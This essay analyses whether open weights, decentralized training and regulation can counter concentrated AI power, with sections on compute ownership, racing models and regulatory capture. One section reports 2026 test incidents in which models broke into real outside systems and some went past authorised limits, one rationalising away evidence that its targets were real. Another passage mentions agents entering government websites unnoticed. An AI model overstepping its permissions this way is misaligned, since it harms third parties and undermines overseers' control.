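Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model costs $2 billion, an hour of an AI agent's work costs $2 to supply, and customers want 1 billion hours a year. If one firm supplies all of them, its average cost is $2 + $2 = $4 an hour. If ten firms each train their own model and sell 100 million hours, their average cost is $20 + $2 = $22 an hour. The industry spends an extra $18 billion on nine more models that do much the same job. Any firm that pulls ahead can undercut the rest and still make a profit. Vipra and Korinek therefore see a tendency towards *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, but only for the most capable models. They expect intense competition among less capable models, which are cheaper to train.

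The result depends heavily on the size of the market. If customers wanted 100 billion hours, one firm's average cost would be $2.02 and each of ten firms' would be $2.20, and ten firms could probably survive that difference. Growing demand therefore helps competition and growing training costs hurt it, and both have been growing fast. *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article on a later paper by Korinek and Vipra, reports that 14 companies had overtaken the original GPT-4 by October 2024. Competition had pushed prices close to the cost of running the models. But overtaking a model from early 2023 is much easier than matching the newest one, and a firm that sells at running cost never recovers its training costs, so it needs investors who will keep funding it.

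Open weights remove *F* from the formula for everyone except the developer. A company that downloads the model in the example can sell an hour for little more than $2, and so can its competitors. The developer has spent $2 billion and cannot charge much more than they do, so it has to make its money elsewhere, perhaps by selling cloud services, or find a government or a patient investor to cover the loss. Open weights can therefore produce hundreds of suppliers of a model without adding anyone who could train the next one.

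### Who owns the chips

Chip making is the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Publishing a model's weights does not weaken any of these companies' positions, and it probably increases demand for chips.

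Most of those chips go to a few buyers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. These estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out chips smuggled into China.

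A merger authority would not consider this extreme. If Google has 25 per cent and the other four companies split another 46 per cent evenly, the five add about 1,150 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and the many smaller owners probably don't bring the total to 1,800.

However, Amodei's list of who would hold the power needs correcting, because the frontier laboratories mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million, all with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, which trains a competing model. Most of the world's AI compute goes to users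 other than the top laboratories, although Epoch AI thinks the laboratories' share could grow quickly within a few years.

Openness gives customers some protection from the cloud companies, because customers can move an open-weight model from one cloud to another or run it on their own machines, whereas a closed model is available only where its developer chooses to offer it. But the big clouds also make money from hosting open models.

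### A chip rule and an open developer

Nvidia and the five largest owners of compute are all American, so the US government can set terms for nearly everyone who wants their chips. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, is a good test of how much that power matters.

American export controls stop Chinese companies from importing the best Nvidia chips, so they have rented them in data centres in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre abroad to have a licence if the centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. If Moonshot loses overseas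 compute entirely, people familiar with its plans expect the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

By a rough calculation, less frequent releases would leave Moonshot further behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed that frontier by about four months since January 2026 on a broad index of capabilities. If each new Moonshot model arrives four months behind and the frontier then advances steadily, a release every six months would produce an average lag of seven months and a peak of ten. With yearly releases, the lag would average ten months and peak at sixteen. Other open developers might fill some of the gap, but the Chinese ones face the same rule.

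This is fairly strong support for Amodei. A company that gives its models away still needs a great many chips to make new ones on schedule. But the forecast comes from unnamed insiders and assumes a complete cut-off that may not happen. Skilled developers can also do more with scarce chips. Moonshot's rival Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, released in late November, match models three or four times larger.

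These companies need American models as well as American chips. They distil closed American models, a practice that could undercut the chip controls, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it, which is partly why Z.ai missed its November date for a larger model, GLM-5.5. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has turned to those two companies' models instead. A developer short of compute can therefore gain some capability through distillation, but it still depends on companies that have ample compute.

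People who have already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it, so open weights protect users from a government much better than they protect the developer.

### Training over the internet

Howard hoped that volunteers could avoid the big data centres by pooling their own computers. Several groups have now trained models this way, and the main difficulty is the slow connections between the computers.

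During training, each chip works through a batch of text and calculates a *gradient*, a list of small corrections with one entry for every parameter in the model. The chips then average their lists, so that every copy of the model stays the same, and start on the next batch. Inside a data centre, special cables carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, thousands of times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out the consequences for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. With 32 bits for each correction, and every list travelling both up and down the line, one exchange takes

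(2 × 671 billion × 32 bits) ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training the model takes about 235,000 such exchanges, or roughly 5,000 years.

Participants can get round this by sending much less data. Each trains its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges, then sends only the largest corrections, heavily rounded, and saves the rest for the next round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet up to March 2026, which used both methods. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then sent 64 of every 4,096 corrections, at 2 bits each. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy nearly 95 per cent of the time. The finished model has 72 billion parameters and performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on almost twice as much text.

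The engineering is impressive, but the run was tiny by frontier standards. At most 20 participants contributed to any round. If each had the required minimum of eight B200 chips, they had 160 between them, equivalent to about 360 H100s. OpenAI was using nearly 5,000 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The participants also weren't hobbyists, since eight B200s cost far more than most people could spend.

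*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what Howard had in mind. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. Each contributor's machine held only a slice of the model, so no contributor could take all of it. Even here, one central service admitted every machine and assigned it a slice.

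In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text, which is within the range Epoch AI described. Internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so they would meet in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because volunteers would have to find so many chips. It thinks the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, so there could still be large community models some way behind the frontier.

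Techniques that let volunteers combine their machines can also let large companies combine their data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a single training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It would draw 10 gigawatts, more than any one place could easily supply.

### The same model on a thousand chips and on a million

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has the same model, but some have more chips to run it on than others.

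Suppose two owners download the same model on the same day, one with 1,000 chips and the other with 1,000,000. Each copy of the model occupies 10 chips and can run 50 agents at once, so the small owner has 5,000 agents and the large owner has 5 million. Both set their agents to search the world's most widely used software for security flaws, a job that takes 1 million agent-hours. The large owner finishes in 12 minutes. The small owner takes 200 hours, or just over eight days, which is too late to repair the flaws before the large owner can exploit them.

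Publication still helped the small owner, which previously had no agents. But the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the number of chips, and the small owner can remove it only by paying for more of them. Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to figures in The Business Times. At that price, renting 1,000 chips for a year costs about $63 million, and renting a million costs about $63 billion.

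The example overstates the large owner's advantage, because few jobs divide so neatly. A thousand times as many agents will not usually make a thousand times as many discoveries, since they duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments. For many purposes, the number of copies hardly matters. A hospital that wants a second opinion on a scan needs one copy of the model and gains nothing from the other 99,999. Amodei's claim is most persuasive where people compete directly, as in war, finance, hacking or building better models, and much less so where they just need a tool that is good enough.

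### Cheap models and working alternatives

Much of the benefit of openness comes from that second kind of use. Open models can be far cheaper to run than closed ones, as they were in the British AI Security Institute's tests. A business that can switch to a much cheaper model is in a strong position when its supplier raises prices or changes the terms. It doesn't have to switch, provided the supplier believes it could.

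The best collection of evidence on this side is *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, which the Decentralization Research Center published in October 2026. Vance-Law and Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives, and mapped nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They conclude that AI need not end up concentrated, and that the alternatives can succeed without matching the frontier. They also find that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist for everything else.

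The centre and Amodei largely agree on the facts but differ over how much the frontier matters. If models a few months or a year old can do most of what people want from AI, control of the newest ones is worth less than Amodei supposes. If AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI, a short lead could become a long one, and the local alternatives on the map would offer little reassurance. The map also shows that these systems work, but not that many people use them. Some of the evidence comes from interested parties, since OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI each wrote the case study of its own project.

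Applications are the easiest part of the chain to enter. Open weights make entry safer because a firm that runs its own copy of a model cannot lose access to it. With a closed model, the supplier may become a competitor. Vipra and Korinek worry that model developers will move into their customers' businesses, much as online marketplaces have been accused of copying their sellers' products.

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a way to rely less on giant models. A program called a router would send each question to the most suitable of thousands of specialised models, using ratings from independent judging models. Small developers would then find customers without building a model that does everything. Most of the team work at Martian, a company that sells such routing. The idea is sensible, but whoever runs a popular router would have considerable power, because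 they would decide which models people used.

### Votes in organisations without owners

A similar problem has come up in Bittensor, the network used to train Covenant-72B. Bittensor coordinates its participants through a blockchain, a shared record designed so that no single party controls it. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left the network. It accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over the whole system, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied the specific charge that he could suspend payments to the company's projects, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

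One dispute is weak evidence, but researchers have measured voting in many similar organisations. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, runs on a blockchain under rules written in software. Members propose changes and vote on them, and no chief executive has the final say. They vote with tokens, which anyone can buy, and each token usually carries one vote.

*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 342 of these organisations, voters who each held more than 5 per cent of the vote on a proposal together controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Turnout averaged about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary corporations. In a separate analysis of 872 organisations, founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes, on average, to decide matters alone in 7.54 per cent, or about 66.

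That last figure also means insiders could not usually decide alone, and large holders may well disagree with one another. Still, although these organisations set out to disperse power, published their rules and let anyone join, a small minority ended up casting most of the votes. In 2024 a large holder of tokens in Compound, a lending project, gathered enough of them to pass a proposal that moved part of the project's reserves into a vault the holder controlled.

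Open weights have the same weakness as one vote per token. Anyone can take part, but participants who can spend more have more influence. A community that trained a model together could instead give each member one vote, as cooperatives do. It would have to check that each member was a different real person, which is difficult on a network built to let members stay anonymous.

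## The argument for rules that hold under any market structure

If the largest users of compute stay ahead despite open weights and pooled computers, a check on their power has to work in a market that stays concentrated. Supporters of rules that hold under any market structure think such rules can provide that check, but they can mean two different things by such rules.

The weak version of the argument is that AI needs binding rules whatever the market looks like. Someone who believes this can also want more competitors, more open weights or the break-up of large companies, but doesn't think these would make rules unnecessary. The strong version is that once the rules are good, the market's structure hardly matters, so governments that spend years trying to create more AI developers are mostly wasting their effort.

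The weak and strong versions need different evidence. The weak version is true if at least one serious risk exists under every market structure and rules can reduce it. The strong version fails if a serious risk grows or shrinks with the number of developers even under good rules. Amodei defends the weak version. In his August post, he supported Anthropic's proposals partly because they slow the leaders and help challengers, which suggests he thinks market structure matters.

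His side relies on four premises: that some serious risks arise under every market structure, that governments cannot change the structure of this market in time, that rules can bind developers without changing how many there are, and that fair institutions can disperse power themselves. If the last premise holds, a regulator need not become the new concentration of power that Baker and Sacks fear. The strong version of the argument also needs the rules to work about equally well in every market, which is much harder to believe.

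### Four risks in three markets

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, because each may need different safeguards. The table below uses a similar division. Racing here means that developers hurry and take risks they would otherwise avoid because they fear a rival will get ahead. The entries assume no rules beyond ordinary law.

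| Risk | One developer | A few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | One company can vet users and withdraw a model, unless someone steals it | Attackers can pick the least careful company | Nobody can withdraw weights that anyone can copy, though defenders have them too |
| Unintended model behaviour | One flaw can reach every user | Flaws differ more, but companies share methods and suppliers | Flaws differ most, but small developers can afford little testing |
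| Abuse by owners | No rival can expose it or take in the victims | Rivals can do both, unless they collude or obey the same government | Each owner has less power, though those with the most chips keep an advantage |
| Racing | None at home, but foreign rivals may remain | Strong, with some chance of an agreement to slow down | Strong among those near the frontier, and agreement is difficult |

Every column lists a serious risk, so the premise that some risks arise under every market structure seems sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an economic reason to expect this. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither made nor bought it, and the harm can be delayed or hard to trace. A developer that does not pay for such harm has too little reason to prevent it, however many competitors it has.

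The strong version is harder to reconcile with the table, because the risks also change across a row, and not all in the same direction. Having a single developer makes it easier to withdraw a dangerous model, but much easier for an owner to abuse power. For the strong version to hold, good rules would have to cancel both differences.

### Racing among two, three or five companies

Economists have tried to calculate how racing depends on the number of developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. If it uses less, it reaches the latter kind of AI later, and safety research has more time. Getting there early improves its chance of winning a large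 commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company wipes out the value of all the companies.

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the hazard accumulated over the whole period. A racing company accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The term *Nr* appears because each company counts only one *N*th of the danger it adds. The rest of the formula is the lure of taking the prize from *N* − 1 rivals. A common rule that sets one pace for everybody gives nobody a head start, and the companies would jointly accept the month whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

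For three companies, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 7.5 per cent and *π* at one half. The racing company then demands 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent for each month of delay, 33 times what the industry would demand under a common rule.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
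| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan calls the figures illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three companies would spend half their compute on research. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, an unlimited common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8 per cent. But in the main case that rule leaves only 0.06 per cent of compute for capability research, nearly halting it. If governments would tolerate only a year's delay, three regulated companies are only slightly safer than two unregulated ones.

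Without a rule, the number of companies matters a great deal in this model. Under a common rule it has no effect, as the strong version predicts, but only because Gan assumes that the total danger depends on the pace at which companies work and not on how many there are. If each company adds its own danger, ten at the regulated pace are more dangerous than two.

Setting *N* to 1 gives the same condition as the common rule, so a lone developer would not race. That developer would still accept a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the model counts only the companies' losses. The public would presumably want a lower risk, and needs a rule to get it even from a monopoly.

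Advocates of openness can also find support here. If every company published all its research findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and Gan's companies would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Releasing a finished model's weights is much less effective, because the developer has already had its head start and can keep the research behind its next model private. Restraint by one company also achieves little. When one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the industry gets about 27 per cent of the benefit of a common rule.

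Other models are more favourable to competition. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can sometimes pause without a regulator. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. When the two firms are level, they pause together if they are only a little beyond that threshold, but race if they are far beyond it, which is when a pause would be most useful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes firms that build on one provider's AI and compete partly on safety. Competition makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but it also reduces the profits they could invest. A company that sells safety to customers who can recognise it has a reason to be careful, but that reason is weaker when the likely victims are not its customers.

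### Four companies and one tester

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered real outside systems during security tests. In most of the known cases, the same outside testing company, Irregular, had set up the exercises. The models were supposed to attack a simulated target without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Irregular confirmed that the same security problems led to the incidents at Google and at other laboratories (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta also blamed the tester's error, according to CTV News.

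The incidents show that unintended behaviour is not confined to one careless company, and that competition among four rich companies did not prevent it. They do not show that competition caused it, or that a single developer would have done better or worse, since a monopoly could have hired the same tester. The four failures were also not independent, because the developers shared one supplier at this point in the chain. An index of developers' market shares would not reveal that shared supplier.

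The tester's mistake only partly explains these incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. In a separate case, the British AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and models from OpenAI and another laboratory still went beyond what it had authorised (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic first treated its incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that its models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. Google's model stopped when it recognised that it had reached real companies, while one of Anthropic's continued despite considerable evidence that it had done so too. Either a safer test environment or better-behaved models would have prevented most of the harm, and a rule could require both of any developer.

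Competition had mixed effects on what the public learned. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and found incidents of its own. A monopoly would have had no competitor's disclosure to prompt such a search. But Google did not confirm its three incidents from May until 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. Irregular says it told the companies in late July, so Google may have known for about seven weeks. A legal deadline for reporting would have applied equally to all four companies.

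### Which is quicker to change

The premise about time is the weakest of the four. Market structure does change slowly when a government tries to change it. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. New AI developers also need chips and data centres, which take years to build.

But laws are slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He thought even the more ambitious policies then under discussion were at least a year behind the technology. Rules can apply to existing companies as soon as they take effect, without anybody having to build a competitor, but this advantage makes them quicker only if a legislature acts.

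Amodei bases such rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. An airliner has to pass the agency's tests whether its maker has one serious rival or twenty. He wants qualified outsiders to test any AI model above a compute threshold before its release. They would test for dangers from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. This is a fair example of a rule that binds companies without changing the market, because it applies regardless of the number of developers. However, it works only if the companies obey it, and they may be powerful enough to resist.

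Still, tests before release would not necessarily end a race. Gan calculates that if every company had to raise safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the companies would respond by moving compute from customers into faster research. The "good rules" in the strong version would therefore have to include separate rules on pace and safety.

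Enforcement also depends on market structure. A regulator can inspect five laboratories far more easily than five thousand, and it cannot inspect someone who publishes dangerous weights anonymously. The same legal duty may therefore be harder to enforce in a dispersed market.

### Why a court might disperse power

Amodei compares a court with a mob to answer the worry that a regulator only moves power to new hands. A judge has enormous power over the defendant but has to apply published law, hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision. A stranger can rely on the same rule next week. Some of the power therefore belongs to anyone who can cite the rule, however unimportant they are.

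An AI regulator could work in a similar way if it published its tests, explained its refusals and let companies appeal. Amodei's proposal moves partway towards this by limiting the power to block models to the four dangers and calling for protection against political favouritism. He also argues that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both.

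The comparison with courts is less helpful because courts mostly judge what has already happened, using centuries of precedent, whereas this regulator would have to predict harm from a new model that few people understand. The comparison also doesn't count against Baker, whose alternative to a regulator is a market in which people can still sue. Amodei needs to show that a testing agency would be more like a court than like an ordinary government department under political pressure, but he says only that institutions can do this "at their best".

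### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) comes closest to stating the strong version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. Some governance plans would merge Western companies' AGI efforts into one project, and Forethought's researchers compared that with leaving several.

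A merger would probably reduce racing within the West, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also slow companies that stay separate. Competition has benefits too, since rivals examine each other's systems and try to look more responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooled compute might extend the American lead enough to allow a pause later, or it might provoke China to pool its own compute and speed up.

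A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, perhaps with help from the intelligence services. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it were large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several small projects. Forethought thinks theft would become harder but the motive for it stronger, and does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

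The researchers see the clearest difference between one project and several on the question of power. A lone project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and could more easily hide *secret loyalties*, which make an AI system serve one person or faction. It would also be closer to the government, because a president who deals with five companies is less entangled with each than one who deals with a single national project.

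A well-designed project could counter some of this, for example by doing only the basic training and safety tests, then sharing models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought concludes that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement seems "much more significant" than the difference between one project and several.

Yet Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. Its reasoning is the best objection to the strong version of the argument. A centralised project's checks and balances would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the people in charge could remove them, and could do so more easily as the project grew stronger. A company with real rivals cannot remove its rivals by changing its own charter. Market structure may matter less than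 good rules while those rules last, but still matter because it affects how long they last.

The researchers say they are very uncertain, and they have not measured how much more the quality of governance matters than the number of projects. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, while Gan's main scenario assumes 75 per cent for a full-speed race. These are not quite the same quantity, but the gap explains much of the disagreement, because someone who expects racing to end in catastrophe will accept more concentration to stop it than someone who mostly fears a coup.

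### Many overseers instead of many developers

A regulator can itself become a single point of failure. In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers proposes avoiding this by dispersing oversight while leaving production concentrated.

Chalmers begins with groups such as DAIR that want affected communities to govern AI. He agrees that a few laboratories have too much power, but asks who counts as the community and how that community would stop its most articulate members from taking over. A network of community-owned models would also need someone to pay for compute and settle disputes, and small models might never produce anything like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

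He prefers the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals without private ownership or state control. Many of these arrangements failed, but some lasted for centuries. In those that lasted, the people who used the resource made the rules and lived with the results. They noticed violations during their own work, as when a farmer waiting for a turn at the water sees a neighbour taking too much. They also had several overlapping ways to enforce the rules, so if one failed, the others still worked.

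Around Valencia in Spain, farmers' associations share out the water in each canal and monitor their own members. A water tribunal above them has met weekly for at least five centuries. Ostrom called such layers *nested enterprises*. Chalmers, who thinks freedom depends on "power being answerable to more than one authority at a time", wants something similar for AI. Oncologists learn what an AI system does to cancer patients by using it, and a central regulator cannot know this in advance. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge careless clinics more, and a public purchasing office could decline to buy. An AI laboratory would have to satisfy all of them, which is harder than capturing one agency.

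This is a version of the weak claim without a central regulator, and it fits unintended behaviour in everyday products very well. A reader commenting on the essay objects that Ostrom's farmers wanted both to use the water and to preserve it, whereas a taxi drivers' association might declare self-driving cars unsafe because they threaten its members' jobs. Professional bodies have behaved this way before. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board had no immunity from competition law. The case supports the objection, but it also shows a higher layer correcting a lower one, much as in Valencia. Chalmers's scheme probably needs courts willing to do that often.

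Insurers can put pressure only on companies that buy insurance, and a laboratory may see little reason to insure against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would enforce minimum precautions at every frontier company. Chalmers presents insurance as one of several checks that need no action by a legislature, but making it compulsory would require legislation.

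Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also propose overlapping authorities, and treat some AI systems as separate holders of power, alongside people, the state and businesses. Their design presupposes a liberal democracy with a market economy. In practice Chalmers's design does too, because a ruler who can command ten AI companies can also command a medical board.

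Chalmers concedes that no number of professional bodies can end the concentration of frontier development, and that securing model weights and limiting dangerous capabilities require states, sometimes acting together. His overseers get their leverage from deciding whether to use a product, so they have none over a race between laboratories or a government that keeps a model for itself. Most of the 2026 test incidents happened before release, when no hospital, insurer or purchasing office could yet refuse the model.

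## Whether rules can bind firms this powerful

Few besides governments can make an AI company change its plans before it releases a model. The strong version of the argument for rules assumes that governments can do this about equally well in any market. Critics answer that large companies influence which rules a legislature passes, how strictly officials enforce them and whether anyone discovers a breach. If the critics are right, market structure affects the quality of the rules, so good rules cannot make market structure irrelevant.

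### One diagnosis and two remedies

Antimonopoly campaigners and free-market critics both make this objection, but they want opposite things done about it.

*Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (von Thun, 2023) criticised laws such as the European Union's AI Act for restricting uses of AI with little regard to the power of the companies involved. Von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopoly, expected a few dominant companies to turn their wealth into political influence, and to use their reputation for expertise to get rules weakened or to distract officials with remote dangers such as human extinction. He thought rules that ignored this power would probably be ineffective, and at worst would protect the leaders by driving smaller firms out of business. He still wanted the rules, and expected them to work better once governments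 had reined in the monopolies, so he accepted only the weak version of the argument.

Sarah Myers West runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and used to advise the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, she points out that these firms have more economic power than many nations, and asks whether any single country can restrain them. While governments fail to coordinate, companies set up their own forums for writing standards, and these become the main place where the industry is governed. The antimonopoly remedy is to reduce the companies' power directly. In *AI and Market Concentration*, Von Thun, Radsch and Nie want governments to block mergers, break up monopolies and regulate cloud computing as a public utility.

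David Sacks also thinks that large companies bend regulators to their purposes, but he concludes that regulators should have less power. He mainly fears rules that look strict but hurt only the large companies' challengers. The antimonopoly authors share that fear, but they also worry about rules too weak to constrain any company. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls the weakening of rules under industry pressure *corrosive capture*.

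Each side has a fair criticism of the other. An authority that could break up Google would be very valuable to anyone who controlled it, including a president who held a grudge against the company. But a company that no agency supervises keeps whatever power it has, and Sacks relies on competitors to limit that power in an industry that few companies can afford to enter.

### How an industry captures its regulator

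The theory that Sacks cites comes from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A state can subsidise firms, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices, and politicians want votes and campaign money in return. Many people had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, and treated bad regulation as a mistake.

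A hypothetical example illustrates the unequal stakes that Sacks described. Suppose a rule lets five firms overcharge 100 million customers by $2 each a year. Each firm gains $40 million a year, so it could sensibly spend several million on lobbying to keep the rule. Each customer loses only $2, which doesn't justify the time needed to learn that the rule exists.

Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Concern for the road surface cannot explain why Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

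Other scholars have added two mechanisms to Stigler's votes and money. An agency needs people who understand the industry, most of whom work in it, and officials who hope to work there later have a reason not to make enemies. Both mechanisms are likely to be strong in AI. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000, roughly twice the top of the ordinary American civil service pay scale. Even the companies can miss what their systems do. In mid-2026 OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI did not notice, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions.

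Having more competitors would probably make capture harder, but would not end it. Stigler's paper also describes how trades with thousands of small practitioners use occupational licensing to keep newcomers out. But a few large firms can organise more easily. If five firms share the benefit of a favourable rule equally, each gets a fifth and has good reason to lobby, whereas one of 10,000 gains so little that it can leave the lobbying to the others.

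### Airlines and medicines

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes on flights between American states from 1938. A company that wanted to start an airline had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required it, and the existing airlines could argue that it was not needed. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to enter the main long-distance business and approved none. Airlines that flew only within California were outside its control. In 1975 they charged about $19 for the 338 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while regulated airlines charged about $39 for almost the same distance from Chicago to Minneapolis. Congress began to remove the controls in 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984.

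The Civil Aeronautics Board is a very strong example for Sacks, but it did a different job from the one Amodei has in mind. The board decided whether the market needed another airline, while the Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model, decides whether an aircraft is safe. Congress kept the FAA when the board closed.

An industry can capture a safety agency too. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so the agency depended heavily on its engineers and could not easily punish it without hurting a national industry. The duty to prove an aircraft safe is harder to enforce against a company the country cannot do without, even if the duty itself may be the same in every market.

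Some agencies have resisted the industries they regulate. Carpenter and the historian David Moss collected several cases of partial or doubtful capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They think people are too quick to call an agency captured, and want evidence first that the industry set out to divert policy from the public interest and succeeded.

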